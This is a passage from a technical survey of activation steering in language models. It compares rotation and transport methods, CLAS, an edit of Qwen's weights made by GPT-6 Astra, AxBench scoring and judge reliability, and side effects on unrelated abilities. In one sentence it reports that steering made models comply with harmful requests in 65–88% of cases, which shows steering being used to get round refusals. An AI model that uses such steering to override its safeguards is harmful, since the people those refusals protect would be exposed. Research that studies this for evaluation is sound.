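Adding a concept vector to an activation usually makes the activation longer. In the toy example from the first section, steering moved the activation from (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6), and its length rose from 3.2 to 4.9. The added length has little direct effect on the next layer, since most transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them. But the layer then adds its output to the longer vector, so that output makes up a smaller share of the total. If the push is very large, later layers have much less influence on the result.

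A rotation changes the activation's direction without changing its length. Turning (3, 1) to point the same way as (4.2, 2.6) gives about (2.7, 1.7), which still has length 3.2. Spherical Steering rotates the activation along the shortest arc towards the concept's direction.

Angular Steering, a 2025 method by Vu and Nguyen, rotates within a fixed plane. Let b₁ and b₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane, with b₁ pointing along the concept, and let p be the part of the activation that lies in the plane. The steered activation is

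h' = h − p + |p|(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

The experimenter controls the steering with an angle θ instead of a coefficient, and every activation ends up at θ wherever it started. In Selective Steering, Dang and Ngo instead rotate p by θ from its original position, and only at the layers that pass their opposite-sign test.

For example, suppose h = (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the plane is spanned by the first two coordinate axes. With θ = 90°, Angular Steering gives (0, 5, 12) and Selective Steering gives (−4, 3, 12). With θ = 0°, Angular Steering gives (5, 0, 12), while Selective Steering leaves h unchanged.

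All of these have length 13. Dang and Ngo state that the Angular Steering formula changes the activation's length, and they present Selective Steering as the correction. But the formula as they print it keeps the length the same by Pythagoras' theorem, because h − p is perpendicular to the plane and the new part in the plane is as long as the old one.

Angular Steering removes any difference in angle between activations in the plane, whereas Selective Steering preserves those differences by turning every activation by the same angle. This can move some activations towards the concept and others away from it. For example, with θ = 90°, an activation that starts at −90° ends up pointing along b₁, while one that already points along b₁ turns away from it.

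Dang and Ngo rotated the activations of eight models through a full circle in 10-degree steps. Perplexity never exceeded 2, their threshold for unstable text, with Selective Steering, but it often did with Angular Steering, especially in small models. Both formulas preserve the activations' length, so the improvement more likely comes from steering fewer layers or from turning each activation relative to its starting point.

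Linear-AcT makes activations for neutral text resemble those for the target by affine transport,

h'ᵢ = aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ,

where aᵢ rescales each number and bᵢ shifts it. Suppose that one number has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on neutral text, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on cheerful text. If the two distributions have the same shape, the map is h' = 0.5h + 2.5. It raises a value of −1 by 3 and a value of 1 by 2, and leaves a value of 5 where it is. The average difference would add 2 to all three. Linear-AcT can thus match the spread of the target activations as well as their centre, but it ignores how the numbers vary together.

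| Method | What it does | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Adds the same vector to every activation | Differences between activations |
| Spherical Steering | Turns each activation towards the concept | Length |
| Angular Steering | Sets the angle within a plane | Length, and everything outside the plane |
| Selective Steering | Turns by a fixed angle within a plane | Length, everything outside the plane, and distances between activations |
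| Linear-AcT | Rescales and shifts each number | The order of activations on each number |

### Letting the activation set the strength

In Linear-AcT, the size of the push depends on the activation. The same is true of several other methods, but they are easier to interpret because they push along one direction and vary only the coefficient.

- **CAST** (conditional activation steering) has a gate at each layer that switches a fixed coefficient on or off.
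- **DSAS** (dynamically scaled activation steering) multiplies a fixed coefficient by the output of a logistic probe, which lies between 0 and 1.
- **PSR** (prompt steering replacement), Heyman and Vandeputte's method of imitating a steering prompt, learns the direction along with the strength.
- **CLAS** (contextual linear activation steering) takes its direction from a probe or an average difference and learns a coefficient that can be any positive or negative number.

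CAST seems best suited to behaviours such as refusal, where the main question is whether to steer at all. It can't push harder on one token than on another, and neither CAST nor DSAS can reverse the push partway through a reply.

The CLAS formula is

h' = h + (c · [h, 1])d,

where d is the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and c is a "sensing vector" with one more entry than the activation. The extra entry multiplies the constant 1. If all the other entries are zero, the method reduces to steering with a fixed coefficient at each layer.

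In two dimensions, let d = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (−0.6, −0.8, 4.6). For the activation (3, 1), the coefficient is −1.8 − 0.8 + 4.6 = 2. For (6, 3), it is −3.6 − 2.4 + 4.6 = −1.4, so CLAS pushes against d. This c gives the same edit as the earlier LoReFT example, but training can produce many other rules, including ones that depend on features unrelated to d.

The experimenter starts the sensing vectors at zero and supplies ten prompts with answers that show the target behaviour, such as a programming problem that names no language, answered in C++. Gradient descent then adjusts the sensing vectors at all layers together to make the answers more probable, while the model's weights and the steering vectors stay fixed. This took just over three minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 65 minutes for the grid search, because each training step processes a complete answer in one pass instead of generating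 it token by token.

Learning from ten answers could still lead to overfitting. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so the sensing vectors contain 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 trained values.

### CLAS against fixed coefficients

The table gives percent accuracy over the 11 tasks, averaged across the four models. Every method in a row uses the same steering vectors.

| Vector | Fixed coefficient | DSAS | CLAS |
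|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66.2 | 67.2 | 79.3 |
| Logistic regression | 68.0 | 66.7 | 76.1 |
| Average difference | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 |

CLAS performed best overall with every vector on every model. Its advantage was largest on complex tasks. With RFM vectors, it raised accuracy from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics and from 59% to 94% on avoiding repetition. The gain was only 1.5 points on positive sentiment, and CLAS did slightly worse than the fixed coefficient on pompous vocabulary.

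The comparison between CLAS and a fixed coefficient changes more than one thing at once. CLAS sets a separate strength for each layer, whereas the fixed coefficient is the same at every layer, and CLAS also learns from example answers rather than from grades. DSAS varies the push with context but did no better than a fixed coefficient. The paper suggests that this is because a single coefficient scales all of DSAS's gates, and the gates learn to detect when to steer but not how strongly.

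A further experiment provides clearer evidence that context matters. The researchers asked models to return a document three times in a structured format, using steering to make one version negative and another positive while leaving the third an exact copy. They also tried this with simple and complex vocabulary, and with wordy and summarised text. None of the 40 fixed coefficients they tested did well on both altered versions, because a positive coefficient favours one and a negative coefficient favours the other. Large coefficients often broke the format altogether. With CLAS, all four models succeeded on both altered versions and usually copied the third almost perfectly.

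### CLAS against fine-tuning and prompting

In this study, ReFT and LoRA each learned a single direction per layer. Like CLAS, ReFT therefore adds a direction multiplied by an amount that depends linearly on the activation. LoRA does the same, but computes the amount from the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron. The important difference is that ReFT and LoRA learned the direction from the same ten answers as the amount, while CLAS used up to 200 additional labelled prompts to find it. Those labels are easier to produce than full answers, but they give CLAS more information.

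On ten of the tasks, CLAS averaged 79.1% across the four models, compared with 75.5% for LoRA and 75.1% for ReFT. CLAS led on the three larger models, and ReFT led on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65.1% against 58.3% for CLAS. These averages exclude the task of complying with harmful requests, where CLAS scored 65% to 88% and neither fine-tuning method exceeded 2%. Fine-tuning did better on some tasks, including translation, where LoRA beat CLAS on all four models.

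Describing the task in a prompt worked nearly as well as CLAS. Over the same ten tasks, prompting averaged 86.8% on Qwen2.5 7B, slightly above CLAS at 86.3%, but CLAS led on the other three models. Much of that gap comes from the task of refusing toxic requests, where prompting scored 44% to 68% and CLAS scored 86% to 100%. For most of the other tasks, writing a sentence of instructions would be easier than training sensing vectors.

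To measure interference, the researchers steered towards one task and tested the model on all 11. The results for Llama 3.1 70B don't fully support their conclusion that CLAS avoids the severe losses of ReFT and LoRA. Steering this model towards step-by-step mathematics lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 6 points with CLAS and by 46 with a fixed coefficient. Steering it towards refusing toxic requests lowered the same accuracy by 88 points with CLAS and by 6 with the fixed coefficient.

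The training data may explain the larger loss. All ten answers show the target behaviour, so nothing in training penalises the sensing vector for steering just as strongly on unrelated questions. Adding a few ordinary prompts with ordinary answers might help train the method not to steer when it shouldn't.

### Steering with random directions

Random directions used in place of the RFM vectors had little effect with a fixed coefficient. On Qwen2.5 7B, a random direction scored 32.0%, about the same as no steering. With CLAS it scored 72.4%, compared with 86.5% for RFM vectors. Changing a single number in the activation at each layer scored 64.0%. Random directions or single-number changes were competitive with RFM on six of the 11 tasks, including mathematics and translation.

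One plausible explanation is that a push along almost any direction affects the output, but whether it helps depends on the context. Suppose a push along d makes the wanted token more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half. A fixed coefficient gains nothing on average, but a sensing vector that predicts which half a context belongs to can give the push the right sign each time. Much of the useful information can therefore be in the sensing vector, so good results with CLAS are weak evidence that the steering vector represents the target concept.

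To find out whether the directions represent concepts, the researchers tested them as detectors. They projected each prompt's last activation onto the direction and trained a linear model to predict the concept from that one number. These are the ranges of accuracy across the four models, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 93–97% | 98–99% |
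| LoRA | 70–74% | 90–97% |
| ReFT | 68–74% | 89–96% |
| Random | 66–68% | 85–96% |

The paper concludes that CLAS offers both good steering and reliable monitoring, while fine-tuned directions are barely better than random ones for monitoring. However, RFM had a large advantage because it had learned its directions by detecting these same concepts. For ReFT and LoRA, the researchers tested the directions added to the activations as detectors. Both methods also learn a vector that sets the strength of the push based on the activation, much like CLAS's sensing vector, and that vector would be the more natural detector.

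### GPT-6 Astra's edit as steering

A widely discussed experiment from November 2026 also turned out to use context-dependent steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics without gradient training. This small model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra edited about 0.016% of Qwen's weights and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers described this as a language model "natively" editing weights.

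Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering. The mathematics is simple, as Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. Their average difference in activations, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u for looping. Astra then changed columns of the output matrix W in the multilayer perceptrons of two layers:

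wⱼ → wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u.

With α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along u. Astra used α = 6, which reverses the column's contribution and makes it five times as large. If g is the list of hidden-unit values that W multiplies, the edit adds

(v · g)u

to the residual stream, where vⱼ = −α(uᵀwⱼ) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest. As in CLAS, the direction is fixed and the amount depends linearly on current activations.

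Any change to W in which every column moves along the same direction can be written this way, including the LoRA updates on the 11 tasks. The formula alone therefore can't be used to distinguish weight editing from steering, and Astra was doing both. The better reason to call it steering is that Astra found u by the standard average-difference method. Hsu and Belkin have an interest in this reading because they helped develop CLAS, but Barry derived the same formula independently. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) also treats the edit as activation steering and lists replications with other frontier models.

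Astra found the direction in 15 minutes but took about eight hours to decide which columns to edit and how strongly. On training problems, the original model's accuracy was about 9%. Editing every column raised it to 33% with α = 1 and 48% with α = 3. Editing only the 64 columns per layer that wrote most along u, with α = 6, raised it to 55%.

Barry replaced this search with a linear program, which finds the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount while hardly moving productive ones. A custom solver took about a minute per run. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

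Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the edit by keeping Astra's direction and training a sensing vector to set the strength. They also report that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. Barry's results for mathematics were similar but showed a smaller gap, with a direction from real output scoring 47.8% and Astra's scoring 51.7%.

The edit adapts to context only moderately. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that the push was 40% to 56% larger on looping text than on reasoning that finished, so it also acts on text that doesn't need it. Syed then used gradient descent to train small sets of weights in the first three layers. An edit to four columns worked almost like adding the same vector to every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model instead made it about as accurate as the edited one.

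Syed compared a similar edit of 1,398 weights with Astra's. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Syed's scored 45.7% and Astra's 52.1%. At this limit, the model finished 88% of its answers with Syed's edit, and 52% of those were right. With Astra's, it finished 68%, and 77% of those were right. A nearly constant push may stop the model before it has solved the problem.

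Combining Astra's edit with a larger gradient-trained edit at half strength worked best, scoring 62.2%. The score was 59.8% with the trained edit at quarter strength and 49.7% at full strength, which was worse than Astra's edit alone. Syed compared these strengths on the test problems, so 62.2% may be slightly optimistic.

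## Measuring steering strength and output quality

Most steering targets, such as a cheerful tone, have no correct answer to check against, unlike a mathematics problem. Experimenters therefore need another way to measure how much steering changed the output and whether the text is still usable. Their choice of measure can change which method ranks first.

### Probabilities, success rates and ratings

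The measure that takes the least work, used in the tests of CAA, is the probability a model gives to the letter of the matching answer on a two-choice question. If steering raises that probability from 0.40 to 0.65, the effect is 0.25. This measure needs no judge and can detect small effects. But the average probability can rise without changing any answer. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.40 on every question, the other letter is still more likely each time. The measure also doesn't show whether the model's prose is fluent, and effects on letters don't always carry over to free text.

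Another measure is the share of attempts that succeed, as on the 512-concept benchmark, where GPT-4o marks each answer 1 or 0. The result is easy to understand, but a 0 doesn't show whether the steering was too weak or too strong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* distinguishes these failures by labelling answers under-steered, successful or over-steered. In its example, the experimenter steers a model towards emojis and asks what machine learning is. The under-steered reply is a plain definition, the successful one includes an emoji, and the over-steered one turns into a long row of them.

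A program can score outputs for a few steering targets. Heyman and Vandeputte steered models towards formatting rules that a script can check. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of the rules when they applied their method at every layer, and 85.7% when the rule was in the prompt. Gemma 2 2B did slightly better with steering (68.7%) than with prompting (66.8%). They still needed a language model to judge whether the text was coherent.

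Most concepts are too loosely defined for a script to check, so researchers ask a language model to rate the text. AxBench does this on a large scale, and many later papers report the AxBench score.

### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four test sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of SAE features. Some are clear topics, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", but others, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", would fit almost any text. Roughly two thirds concern ordinary text, and the rest code or mathematics.

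The training data is synthetic. For each concept, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that incorporate the concept. The Gemma model itself wrote the answers without the concept, and the same ones are used for every concept.

This design probably handicaps difference-in-means, because the average difference between the two groups of answers includes more than the concept. Different models wrote the two groups. The groups can also differ in genre, because the positive answers respond to instructions that suit the concept, while the negative ones cover every genre. Xenos and colleagues got better AxBench scores when they measured each concept from the average of all the concepts instead of from the concept-free answers. This would be expected if the usual vector contains a difference in authorship, because the same model wrote every concept's positive examples, and subtracting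 their average removes that difference.

To test a vector, Wu and colleagues drew ten general requests per concept from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions. The model answered each request at 14 steering strengths, in up to 128 tokens. To set each strength, they multiplied the highest value that the concept's direction reached on a separate set of passages by a factor between 0.2 and 5. They chose the factor that scored best on five of the requests and reported its score on the other five.

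They made this choice separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all SAE features, but Wu and colleagues used a single factor only while tuning the training settings of some methods. AxBench's SAE features had individual strengths, though Jørgensen and Hansen tuned theirs more finely.

### Three ratings and their harmonic mean

GPT-4o mini gives each reply three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2. The ratings have separate prompts, all with an instruction to write a short explanation before the number.

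- **Concept:** whether the concept is absent, present but minimal or awkward, or fully worked in.
- **Relevance:** whether the reply is on the topic of the request. The judge ignores whether it is informative.
- **Fluency:** how natural the writing is, whatever it is about.

Wu and colleagues first tried a single combined rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They added a fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with disjointed fragments that touch on both the concept and the request.

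The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F).

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An ordinary average would give a reply rated 2, 2 and 0 a score of 1.33, even if the reply was gibberish.

In one AxBench example, Gemma 2 9B has to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. With a prompt, it compared nature to a master artist and explained how birds' beaks evolve, which earned ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. With an SAE feature, it wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described it like a well-attended event, which earned 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. With a supervised steering vector (SSV), it produced incoherent text,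 which earned 1 for the concept and 0 for the other two ratings, for an overall score of 0.

Because the ratings are whole numbers, a reply can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.9 could mean that 60% of replies score 1.5 and the rest score 0, or that 90% score a mediocre 1 and the rest score 0. A user can't tell from the average alone which to expect.

### Good detectors that steer badly

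AxBench also tests whether each method can detect its concept in a passage. It measures this by AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some of the passages without the concept are deliberately made harder by using a related word in a different sense. The table gives the results from early 2025, averaged over the four sites.

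| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
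| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The linear probe detects concepts as well as difference-in-means does, but its steering score is less than half as high. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. These results support the warning from neuroscience that something that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. The detection test isn't very demanding, though, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

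Tuning explains part of the gap. For methods that can detect as well as steer, including the probe, ReFT-r1 and SSV, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best detection on ten concepts. For LoRA and LoReFT, they chose the settings that gave the best steering. This probably hurt SSV most. Its output was incoherent at a steering factor of 0.2, the smallest they tried, so every factor they tried may have been too large. That would help explain why single vectors trained with the same loss later averaged 0.65.

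Prompting's lead also depends on the model. On the 2B model, prompting scored about 0.7, and LoReFT beat it by 0.003 at layer 10. On the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07, well ahead of every other method.

### Methods that have passed prompting

In July 2025, *On representation steering* described activation methods as lagging behind prompting on AxBench. Several have since outscored prompting on at least one model. The table gives scores at the layer 20 sites. Concepts are "seen" if they were part of a method's training and "unseen" otherwise.

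| Method | 2B, seen | 9B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| LoReFT with the RePS loss | 0.805 | 0.757 | – | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| PSR at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 | – | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), has the highest scores. Given a description c of the concept, its trained network v moves the activation in N small steps:

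hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c).

The network recomputes the direction after each step, so the path can curve. T serves as the coefficient. Jin and colleagues used three steps and set T to 2 for every concept, so they did no per-concept tuning of FLAS. With only one step, its score on unseen concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.837 on the 2B model, still above the score for prompting. However, FLAS needs many training concepts to outperform prompting, with the crossover somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

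FLAS's lead of 0.022 over prompting on unseen concepts with the 9B model is effectively a tie. Jin and colleagues took prompting's scores from earlier papers but tested FLAS on their own random sample of 100 concepts, because AxBench's list of held-out concepts isn't public. On the 2B model, sampling 100 concepts added an uncertainty of about 0.05 either way, so FLAS's lead of 0.253 is far too large to be sampling error.

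Heyman and Vandeputte attribute PSR's lead to stronger expression of the concept. On the 2B model, that lead came with a noticeable drop in relevance. Prompting still outperforms Xenos and colleagues' projected vectors and Jørgensen and Hansen's selected SAE features.

A method that outperforms prompting on AxBench won't necessarily do so in general. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that AxBench's SAE-derived concepts are often very fine-grained and aren't organised by domain or level of detail, and that AxBench samples its requests instead of designing them to test each concept. Wu and colleagues themselves note that Neuronpedia's descriptions favour individual words over abstract ideas. A method that works well for making a model mention rental equipment, for example, may not work well for making it less sycophantic.

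### Tuning for each concept

AxBench picks the best of 14 strengths for each steering method on each concept. Prompting gets one prompt per concept, which GPT-4o mini writes, and AxBench doesn't choose among alternatives. Any advantage from this difference would go to steering, which makes prompting's early lead more convincing.

Tuning has a larger effect when a method has more settings. On AxBench, about two fifths of the projected vectors' lead over plain difference-in-means came from choosing their two extra settings separately for each concept. Someone with only a few examples, or no way to grade replies, should expect a score closer to the default.

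### An average or a minimum standard

The harmonic mean gives its three ratings equal weight. A reply with a faint concept and full relevance (1, 2 and 2) and a reply with a strong concept that only loosely answers the request (2, 1 and 2) both score 1.5. A customer-service company would accept only the first reply.

The alternative is to set a minimum standard for quality and compare how strongly each method expresses the concept while meeting that standard. Xenos and colleagues conclude that their method's lead over other steering methods holds regardless of the standard chosen, although its lead on AxBench was smaller with a strict standard than with none.

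In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on three undesirable traits, whether single-layer steering beat prompting depended on how coherent the text had to be. With Llama 3.1 8B and a required coherence of 80 out of 100, single-layer PSR scored 98.8 for the traits, compared with 95.7 for prompting. When they required text as coherent as the prompted model's, PSR fell to 74.7 and the average difference fell from 49.8 to 30.2. Only methods that steered every layer could match prompting on both trait score and coherence.

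No single standard of output quality is correct, since a novelist and a bank would set different ones. An evaluation is more informative if it shows the steering strength a method reaches at every level of quality, or at least reports each dimension separately, as Yang and colleagues do.

### Changing the judge

Papers that report AxBench scores often use different judges. Wu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Jørgensen and Hansen used GPT-4o, Xenos and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B, and *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used GPT-5 mini. The requests and reply lengths also vary. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested steering on the benchmark's 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, using 64-token replies and its own choice of requests. LoRA scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. The paper warns against comparing its scores with the published ones.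 Only differences between methods within one study are safe to interpret.

GPT-4o mini wrote AxBench's training answers and steering prompts and also graded the results, so it might favour text that resembles its own. *MetaSteer* (2026) raises this concern about steering research in general. Such a bias probably doesn't explain prompting's lead over the simpler methods, because prompting also came first when Xenos and colleagues used a fixed prompt and a judge from a different company.

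Judges often disagree about individual replies. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) had two judges pick the better of a steered and an unsteered reply, or call a tie, in 7,200 comparisons. The judges agreed 59% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges did. Even so, both judges found that the paper's correction improved steering for three of the four kinds of vector, and they disagreed about the fourth, which came from a probe. Random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of replies, but a consistent bias towards one method's style would not.

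### Judges compared with people

Xenos and colleagues ran the most detailed check of an AxBench judge, a study with human raters. It covered ten concepts, with six requests per concept, under five conditions: their projected vector, Linear-AcT, a principal component, CAA and no steering. After they dropped four replies that the judge had failed to grade, 296 remained. Twenty-three people each rated 17 or 18 replies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated fluency from the reply alone, then saw the request for the second rating and the concept for the third, so that knowing the concept couldn't affect the first two.

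The people and the judge ranked the five conditions in the same order. The projected vector scored 1.01 overall with both, and Linear-AcT came next with 0.50 and 0.66. People preferred the projected vector's reply on 58% to 67% of requests, depending on the alternative it was compared with.

Agreement on single replies was much weaker. The rank correlation between people's scores and the judge's was 0.55 for both concept and relevance, and 0.19 for fluency, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. People gave 77% of the replies full marks for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low fluency correlation to this difference in strictness, because ratings bunched at the top leave little variation to correlate. That is plausible, but the study still offers little evidence that the judge can tell which of two replies is more fluent.

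A stricter fluency judge lowers the overall score even when the reply is the same. A reply that earns 2 each for concept and relevance scores 2 overall if the fluency judge is lenient and 1.5 if the judge is strict. This wouldn't change the ranking of methods if it affected every method equally.

The study has other limits. Of the 296 replies, 202 had only one rater, and where several people rated the same reply, their concept ratings matched 55% of the time. The sample excluded code, mathematics and concepts such as punctuation marks, for which successful steering looks like damaged text. The study also left out prompting, so it can't confirm that people would rank prompting above steering. Xenos and colleagues told the raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the reply, since people otherwise marked down the out-of-place mentions that steering is meant to produce. The study therefore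 tests whether the judge applies AxBench's rules as people would, not whether people would want to read the text. Even under these rules, people found the projected vector's reply less fluent than the unsteered one on a third of requests, and less relevant on 41%.

Smaller checks found higher agreement between people and model judges. *MetaSteer* compared GPT-4o mini with one student on 50 steered outputs and found agreement of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, three people rated 600 replies using the paper's three labels, and their kappa with GPT-5 nano was 0.83. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, a judge matched one person's labels 94% of the time. Deciding whether a concept is present, or whether text has collapsed, is easier than grading the text's quality.

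*Steering Without Breaking* also found that its judge was less reliable on fluency. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with people on 99% of sentiment labels and 97% of topic labels, but only 73% of fluency ratings. These figures may be too high, because the people saw the judge's answer and marked whether they agreed with it.

Some of the disagreement between human and judge ratings comes from the quality being rated. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), 30 people rated 200 requests from a model steered to write like a human user, with six ratings for each request. As the steering grew stronger, the average human rating rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5, and the judge's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality, which was also the quality people agreed on least.

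## Side effects on unrelated abilities

Steering can lower a model's accuracy on tasks unrelated to the target, and there are two main explanations. Strong steering may move activations outside the range that later layers can handle, or the steering vector may overlap with the directions that represent other concepts and change those concepts too.

### Activations outside their usual range

During training, the later layers receive activations from only some regions of the space. They may handle an activation far from those regions badly, whatever concept the vector represents. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, looked for evidence in the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt. One expresses the concept and has probability P₊, and the other expresses its opposite and has probability P₋. They tracked two quantities:

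preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference shows which of the two answers the model is more likely to give, and utility shows how likely it is to give either one. Suppose the answers' probabilities, P₊ and P₋, both start at 0.10, and steering lowers them to 0.06 and 0.02. Preference rises from 0 to 1.10 because the first answer is now three times as likely as the second. Utility falls from −1.39 to −2.44 because all other outputs, including nonsense, are now more likely in total.

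In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, utility was highest with little or no steering and fell as the coefficient moved away from zero in either direction. Preference rose roughly in proportion to the coefficient at first, then levelled off. LoRA and direct changes to the weights gave similar curves when scaled up, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering vectors.

Xu and colleagues explain these curves with a "validity" factor,

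D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ,

where m is the coefficient, m₀ is the coefficient that brings the activation closest to its usual region, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. Apart from a constant, utility is proportional to D(m) and preference equals (αm + β)D(m). With α = 1, β = 0, m₀ = 1, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at coefficients of 1, 3 and 5. The preference term is then 1, 1.5 and 1, so raising the coefficient from 3 to 5 weakens the concept as well as damaging the text.

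The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But the utility formula has eight adjustable parameters, because it uses separate values for positive and negative coefficients, and it could fit many smooth curves with a peak in the middle. Xu and colleagues also inferred the usual region from the curves instead of measuring each activation's distance from it. Their results show that the loss follows a regular pattern, which helps with choosing a coefficient, but they are weak evidence about what causes the loss.

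### Concepts that share directions

Overlapping directions can cause side effects even when the push is small. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure this overlap by

damage = (h' − h)ᵀΣ(h' − h),

where h and h' are the activations before and after steering, rescaled to length 1, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. A push costs more if it lies along directions that ordinary activations use heavily. If Σ = diag(4, 0.25), moving an activation by 0.1 along the first axis costs 0.04, and moving it equally far along the second costs 0.0025.

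Across various steering strengths on Qwen2.5 14B, the damage score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. However, a stronger push raises the damage score and lowers accuracy whatever the reason for the loss, so the length of the push alone might have given a similar correlation.

Random vectors provide a better test of whether side effects depend only on the size of the push. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate steered replies for dozens of behaviours on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007, whereas the median significant side effect of a real steering vector was 0.20 to 0.25. If only size mattered, the random vectors should have had similar effects. But the researchers used only coefficients at which the text hadn't broken down, so activations outside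 their usual range could still explain the damage from larger pushes. The best reading of the evidence so far is probably that side effects come from overlap with the representations of other abilities at moderate strengths, and from activations leaving their usual range at high ones.

A third cause applies when the experimenter steers inside the attention layers by changing the queries that determine which earlier tokens a token attends to. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) attributes the resulting loss of general ability to attention moving to different tokens. This can happen without damaging any of the model's concepts.

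A small component of a steering vector can have a disproportionately large effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) identifies directions in which small changes to a CAA vector sharply change its effect. Removing the vector's components along these directions typically shortened it by less than 3% but cut the curvature of the model's response along the vector to a quarter of its original value. Steering along the sharp directions alone tended to reverse the intended behaviour. The paper studies failures on the target behaviour, but the same sensitivity could plausibly make side effects hard to predict from the size of the steering vector.

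### Steering within a loss budget

Since some damage seems hard to avoid, one can decide in advance how much to accept. Raj tested this approach with average-difference vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours from the original CAA study up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

Three multiple-choice benchmarks were under protection: MMLU (general knowledge in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text). The budgets allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For each combination, the procedure was:

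1. Choose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone, ignoring the benchmarks.
2. At that layer, rule out any coefficient whose loss might exceed the budget on any of the three benchmarks. "Might" means that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval falls beyond the limit.
3. From the rest, keep the coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no other qualifies.
4. Freeze the setting and test it on new questions for both the behaviour and the benchmarks.

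A setting passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limit.

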